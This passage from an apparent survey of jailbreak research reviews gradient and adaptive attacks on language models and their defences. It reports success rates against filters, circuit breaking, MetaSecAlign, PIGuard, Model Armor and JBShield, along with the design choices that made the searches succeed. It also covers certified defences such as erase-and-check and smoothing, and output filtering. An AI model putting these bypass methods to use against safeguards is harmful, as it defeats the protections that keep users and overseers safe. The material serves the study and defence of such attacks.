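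ARCA solved 11.1% of these problems and GBDA 3.1%. When the searches could change ten times as many tokens as the known solution needed, the rates rose to 30.6% and 9.5%. GPT-2 is an easier target than a chat model, so if a search fails on GPT-2, its failure on Vicuna is almost no evidence that Vicuna is robust.

Carlini and colleagues also attacked four versions of models that accept images. They adjusted the pixels to make a chosen harmful opening more likely, and succeeded every time. They took both results as support for a conjecture that a better text search would break text-only models too. GCG, which Zou and colleagues published a month later, proved the conjecture right. But the image result was weak support for it, because an image can produce input vectors that no text can. The unsolved test problems were a better reason to doubt that Vicuna was robust.

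A capable search can also fail because of its setup. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models*, attacked Llama 3 8B behind a filter that rejects improbable text. Their search reached an 88% success rate in 100 steps. They then changed one design choice at a time.

| Version of the search | Success rate |
|---|---|
| All design choices in place | 88.0% |
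| Candidate tokens chosen by gradient | 42.7% |
| Every search started from the same suffix, not from the last one found | 36.0% |
| Tokens allowed to change when converted to text and back | 9.3% |
| Attack optimised on the model alone, ignoring the filter | 8.0% |

A tester using either of the last two versions would have reported that the filter stops more than 90% of attacks, but the full search with 500 steps succeeded 99.3% of the time. The scores are based on stock refusal phrases, but every version was scored the same way.

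The same search did much worse against defences that randomly alter the prompt before the model reads it, and the models still refused 62% to 88% of the time. Chen and colleagues do not believe these figures. A 20-token suffix can change what a request appears to ask for, for instance by telling the model to refuse and explain the danger, and a detector could then reasonably pass the request as harmless. They think the randomness mostly confuses the search, because the same candidate gets a different score each time it is tested, so the search misses suffixes that would work.

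### Attacks adapted to the defence

Papers that propose a defence usually test it on a fixed list of older attacks or with a general-purpose search. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) instead chose an attack to suit each of 12 published defences and gave it ample computing power. Each attack repeats the same loop: propose prompts, score the model's responses, and use the best prompts to improve the next proposals. The proposals can come from a gradient-based search, a language model that learns from the scores, or one that rewrites the best prompts so far. They also ran an online contest where more than 500 people tried to break the defences by hand.

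Most of the 12 defences had originally reported success rates near zero for attackers. The adapted attacks exceeded 90% against most of them.

| Defence | How it works | Success rate of an adapted attack |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching | Mark the trusted text, or repeat the user's request after the untrusted text | Above 95% |
| RPO | Adds a protective prompt found by optimisation | 98% |
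| Circuit breaking | Trains the model to disrupt its own harmful states | 100% |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model to ignore instructions planted in documents | 96% |
| PIGuard | Screens the input with a separate classifier | 71% |
| MELON | Runs the model a second time on a hidden harmless task and compares its actions | 95% |

The team used different test sets for different defences, so the rates can't be used to rank them. But two of the rates can be compared with those of older attacks on the same benchmark, where a fixed list of attacks had succeeded as little as 1% of the time against the first pair of defences and 2% of the time against MetaSecAlign.

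In Schwinn and colleagues' experiments, an embedding attack always broke a Llama 3 model defended by circuit breaking, while automated prompt attacks never did. Nasr and colleagues broke the defence with text, using a language model trained to write attack prompts. The embedding attack had exposed a weakness that prompts could also exploit, but only a stronger prompt attack could show that.

People did better than programs. On a selected set of scenarios, the rewriting search succeeded 69% of the time, while the contestants as a group succeeded every time. This compares hundreds of people with one search, so it does not show that a typical person beats the program. Nasr and colleagues also checked all the successful attacks by hand, because automatic judges are also models that an attack can fool. They deliberately did not consider how much effort each attack takes, so their rates describe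 what a determined attacker can do.

A defence that withstands its designers' own adapted attack can still fail against a stronger one. JBShield flags a prompt only if the model's internal states show strong signals of both harmful content and jailbreaking. Its designers modified GCG to weaken the harmful-content signal and reported a 0% success rate on Llama 3 8B. Derya and Sunar (2026), in *Revisiting JBShield*, combined a penalty on that signal with suppression of the refusal direction. Their suffixes succeeded 46.2% of the time on average over five configurations, and 53.4% in the strongest. They then built a replacement that compares the refusal signal across several layers and positions. Their best attack on it succeeded 7% of the time and used 13 times as much computation. Only its designers have tested the replacement so far.

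### Guarantees for tokens and for vectors

A certified defence comes with a proof that covers every attack of a stated kind, including those nobody has found yet. *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) describes erase-and-check, which has the simplest such proof for prompts. Erase-and-check uses a filter that labels text as harmful or safe. It runs the filter on the whole prompt, then on the prompt without its last token, without its last two, and so on until $d$ tokens have been removed. It rejects the prompt if the filter labels any of these versions harmful.

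If the filter recognises a request $P$ as harmful and an attacker appends a suffix of at most $d$ tokens, one of the shortened versions is exactly $P$, so the procedure rejects the prompt whatever the suffix contains. The share of harmful requests with this protection therefore equals the share that the filter catches when there is no attack. On requests from AdvBench, that share was 92% for a filter based on Llama 2 and 100% for a small trained classifier. Without the procedure, a GCG suffix of 12 tokens stopped the small classifier from detecting any harmful requests.

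The cost depends on where the attacker may put the extra tokens. For a prompt that arrives with 30 tokens, the filter has to judge this many versions:

| Added tokens that the guarantee covers | Versions to check |
|---|---|
| Up to 20 at the end | 21 |
| One block of up to 20, anywhere | 411 |
| Up to 6, scattered anywhere | 768,212 |

In Kumar and colleagues' tests, covering six scattered tokens took the small classifier 28 seconds per prompt, compared with 0.01 seconds for a single check. Each additional version of the prompt that is checked is also another chance to reject a harmless prompt by mistake, though with suffixes about 97% or 98% of harmless prompts still got through. The proof covers only tokens added to a request the filter already recognises as harmful, so it doesn't apply if the attacker rewords the request, translates it or wraps it in a long story.

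Another family of defences, called smoothing, judges many randomly altered copies of a prompt and takes a majority vote. SmoothLLM, an early example, changes random characters. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) sets out SmoothLLM's proof, which calculates the chance that most copies escape the attack, assuming that a suffix stops working once a fixed number of its characters change. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) replaces this assumption with a probabilistic one. Both guarantees depend on the attack being fragile, whereas erase-and-check assumes nothing about how the suffix works. Because smoothing needs no access to the model's internals, it can also protect closed models, and *Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing* (2026) presents a version for them.

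Some smoothing methods need no assumption about the attack. Cheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment*, keep $k$ randomly chosen tokens out of $N$ in each copy and hide the rest. If an attacker replaces $R$ tokens, the share of copies that contain none of them is

$$P_0 = \binom{N-R}{k} \Big/ \binom{N}{k}.$$

The attacker can influence only the other copies. At worst, the leading verdict loses a share $1-P_0$ of the votes and the other verdict gains as much. Write $p_A$ and $p_B$ for the two verdicts' shares before the attack. The leading verdict is then safe whenever

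$$p_A - p_B > 2(1-P_0).$$

If each copy keeps 10 of a prompt's 30 tokens, even a unanimous vote guarantees only that replacing one token won't change the verdict. Keeping 3 tokens raises the guarantee to five replacements, but then each copy shows the model a tenth of the prompt. Ordinary models do badly on such fragments, so Cheng and colleagues fine-tune the model on partly hidden prompts. They report that the success rate of gradient-guided attacks fell from 84.2% to 1.2%, while usefulness on harmless requests stayed at 94.1%.

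Their printed condition, $p_A - p_B > 1 - 2P_0$, is easier to meet than the one above and does not always protect the verdict. Suppose a prompt has four tokens, each copy keeps one, and three of the four possible copies look harmful. If an attacker can replace two tokens, $P_0$ is one half, so the condition requires only that $p_A - p_B$ exceed zero. It is 0.5, so the condition is met. But the attacker can replace two of the three tokens that made the copies look harmful, which leaves one harmful vote out of four and changes the verdict.

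Chen and colleagues calculate how many replaced tokens such guarantees can cover for detectors built on current chat models. If each token is hidden with probability 0.1, all $d$ of the attacker's tokens are hidden in a fraction $0.1^d$ of the copies, which is one in 10,000 for four tokens and one in 100,000 for five. The detector in their experiments rejects a prompt if at least about one copy in 22,000 looks harmful, so the guarantee can cover at most four replaced tokens. With a related method that swaps in random tokens, a detector based on GPT-4o had an average guarantee of 2.02 replaced tokens. In a setting that imitates a suffix attack, with more noise, a detector based on Llama 3 8B reached 6.41, while GCG suffixes are typically 20 tokens long. Computing each guarantee took a million altered copies per request.

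Better mathematics cannot extend these guarantees very far, because the number of changed tokens is a poor measure of how much a request has changed. If replacing two particular tokens makes a harmful request harmless, a correct detector must classify the two versions differently, so it cannot have a guarantee that covers two replaced tokens. Yet a paraphrase can be just as harmful as the original without sharing any words with it.

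For vectors, smoothing adds random noise to each coordinate instead of hiding tokens. If a detector gives the right verdict on a share $p_A$ of the noisy copies and an attacker moves the input by a distance $D$, the share is still at least

$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \frac{D}{\sigma}\right),$$

where $\sigma$ is the size of the noise and $\Phi$ gives the probability that a standard bell-curve variable falls below a value. With $p_A = 0.99$, the majority holds for any move shorter than $2.33\sigma$. This covers infinitely many input vectors at once, and the formula takes no more work for a long prompt than for a short one.

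The guarantee needs a lot of noise to cover changes to real tokens. If neighbouring tokens lie a distance 1 apart, replacing 20 of them with neighbours moves the input by $\sqrt{20}$, or about 4.5, which requires $\sigma$ to be about 1.9. With that much noise, even an ideal guesser would confuse a token with its neighbour about 40% of the time, and the detector would be unlikely to reach the 99% that the calculation assumes. With weaker noise, the guarantee covers only small shifts in the vectors, not changes of wording.

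A guarantee for a region of vectors can cover text if the region encloses the embeddings of actual words. *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance* (2025) describes an earlier method that puts the embeddings of all a word's synonyms in one region and checks all of it. This protects a text classifier against any synonym swap but no other change. For models that accept images, the region also has to cover the image vectors, and *Attention! Your Vision Language Model Could Be Maliciously Manipulated* (2025) argues that the guaranteed region is smaller for images than for text.

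### Safety training and filters

Jiang and Haghtalab take their theorem as further evidence that safety training alone is not a sufficient defence. They contrast safety training with filters that check a model's replies after it has written them. Developers like safety training because it adds no delay, while a filter takes time and throws away replies the model has already produced.

The theorem supports this conclusion best for models with public weights, where an attacker can set the embeddings and training cannot remove the inputs that lead to a harmful output. Even there it adds little in practice, because the attacker can undo the training by fine-tuning. The theorem does not apply to a hosted model that accepts only text, so surjectivity alone leaves open the possibility that safety training is enough to protect a chat service.

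The evidence against that possibility comes from text attacks. Nasr and colleagues' prompts defeated every trained defence they tried, and Hu and colleagues' ordinary-sounding requests got past most adversarially trained models. These experiments show that existing training methods fall short, but leave open whether future methods will too. Nasr and colleagues point out that in image recognition, training gave real protection only when the attacks were optimised afresh during training, and then only against attacks of the same kind.

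A filter on the output gets around the theorem because it checks the harmful text itself, whatever input produced it. The attacker then has to find a prompt that gets the model to comply and also gets the exchange past the filter. Suppose a prompt gets the model to comply half the time and gets past the filter one time in ten. If the two are independent, the prompt succeeds 5% of the time. Someone who tries 100 different prompts like this still has a 99.4% chance that at least one works.

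An attacker who adapts does better than one who makes independent attempts, because each attempt shows what the filter lets through. Nasr and colleagues attacked four filters that screen inputs for planted instructions, including Google's commercial Model Armor in front of Gemini 2.5 Pro. Their adaptive search succeeded more than 90% of the time against Model Armor and two other filters, and 71% of the time against the fourth, PIGuard. The search had access to each filter's confidence score, which a hosted service might not reveal, but contestants also produced 123 successful attacks under the strictest setting. Many successful prompts looked like ordinary office instructions, and a filter strict enough to catch them would also have blocked many harmless messages.

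Nasr and colleagues found that stacking several filters did not solve the problem, but they still call filters a useful, though limited, part of a defence because filters stop unsophisticated attackers. A filter protects only the service that runs it, since someone who downloads the model can leave the filter out.

### When a model reproduces a text

If a model reproduces a newspaper sentence, the publisher may argue in a copyright claim that the developer trained the model on the article. Jiang and Haghtalab warn against this inference when the input is far from normal use, as in their GPT-2 search, where the input vectors could have encoded the whole sentence.

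The warning is much weaker for a short, ordinary prompt. Twenty tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000 carry about 312 bits. Suppose a model that had never seen a particular 300-token passage would need about 3 bits per token, or 900 bits in all, to specify it. The chance that some 20-token prompt would make such a model produce the exact passage is then at most $2^{312-900}$, or about one in $10^{177}$. If a short prompt produces the passage word for word under greedy decoding, the model almost certainly learned it in training, from the article or from a copy elsewhere.

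Many disputed cases lie between these two. An adversarial suffix found by a long search might carry enough information to specify a short sentence. A prompt that quotes half of an article reveals much of the style and subject of the rest. The best check is a control that runs the same search, with the same input length, on passages that the model cannot have seen because they appeared after its training. If the search reproduces those just as often, its success on the disputed passage is not evidence that the model was trained on it. Jiang and Haghtalab's GPT-2 experiment is a control of this kind, and their search reproduced every unseen sentence.
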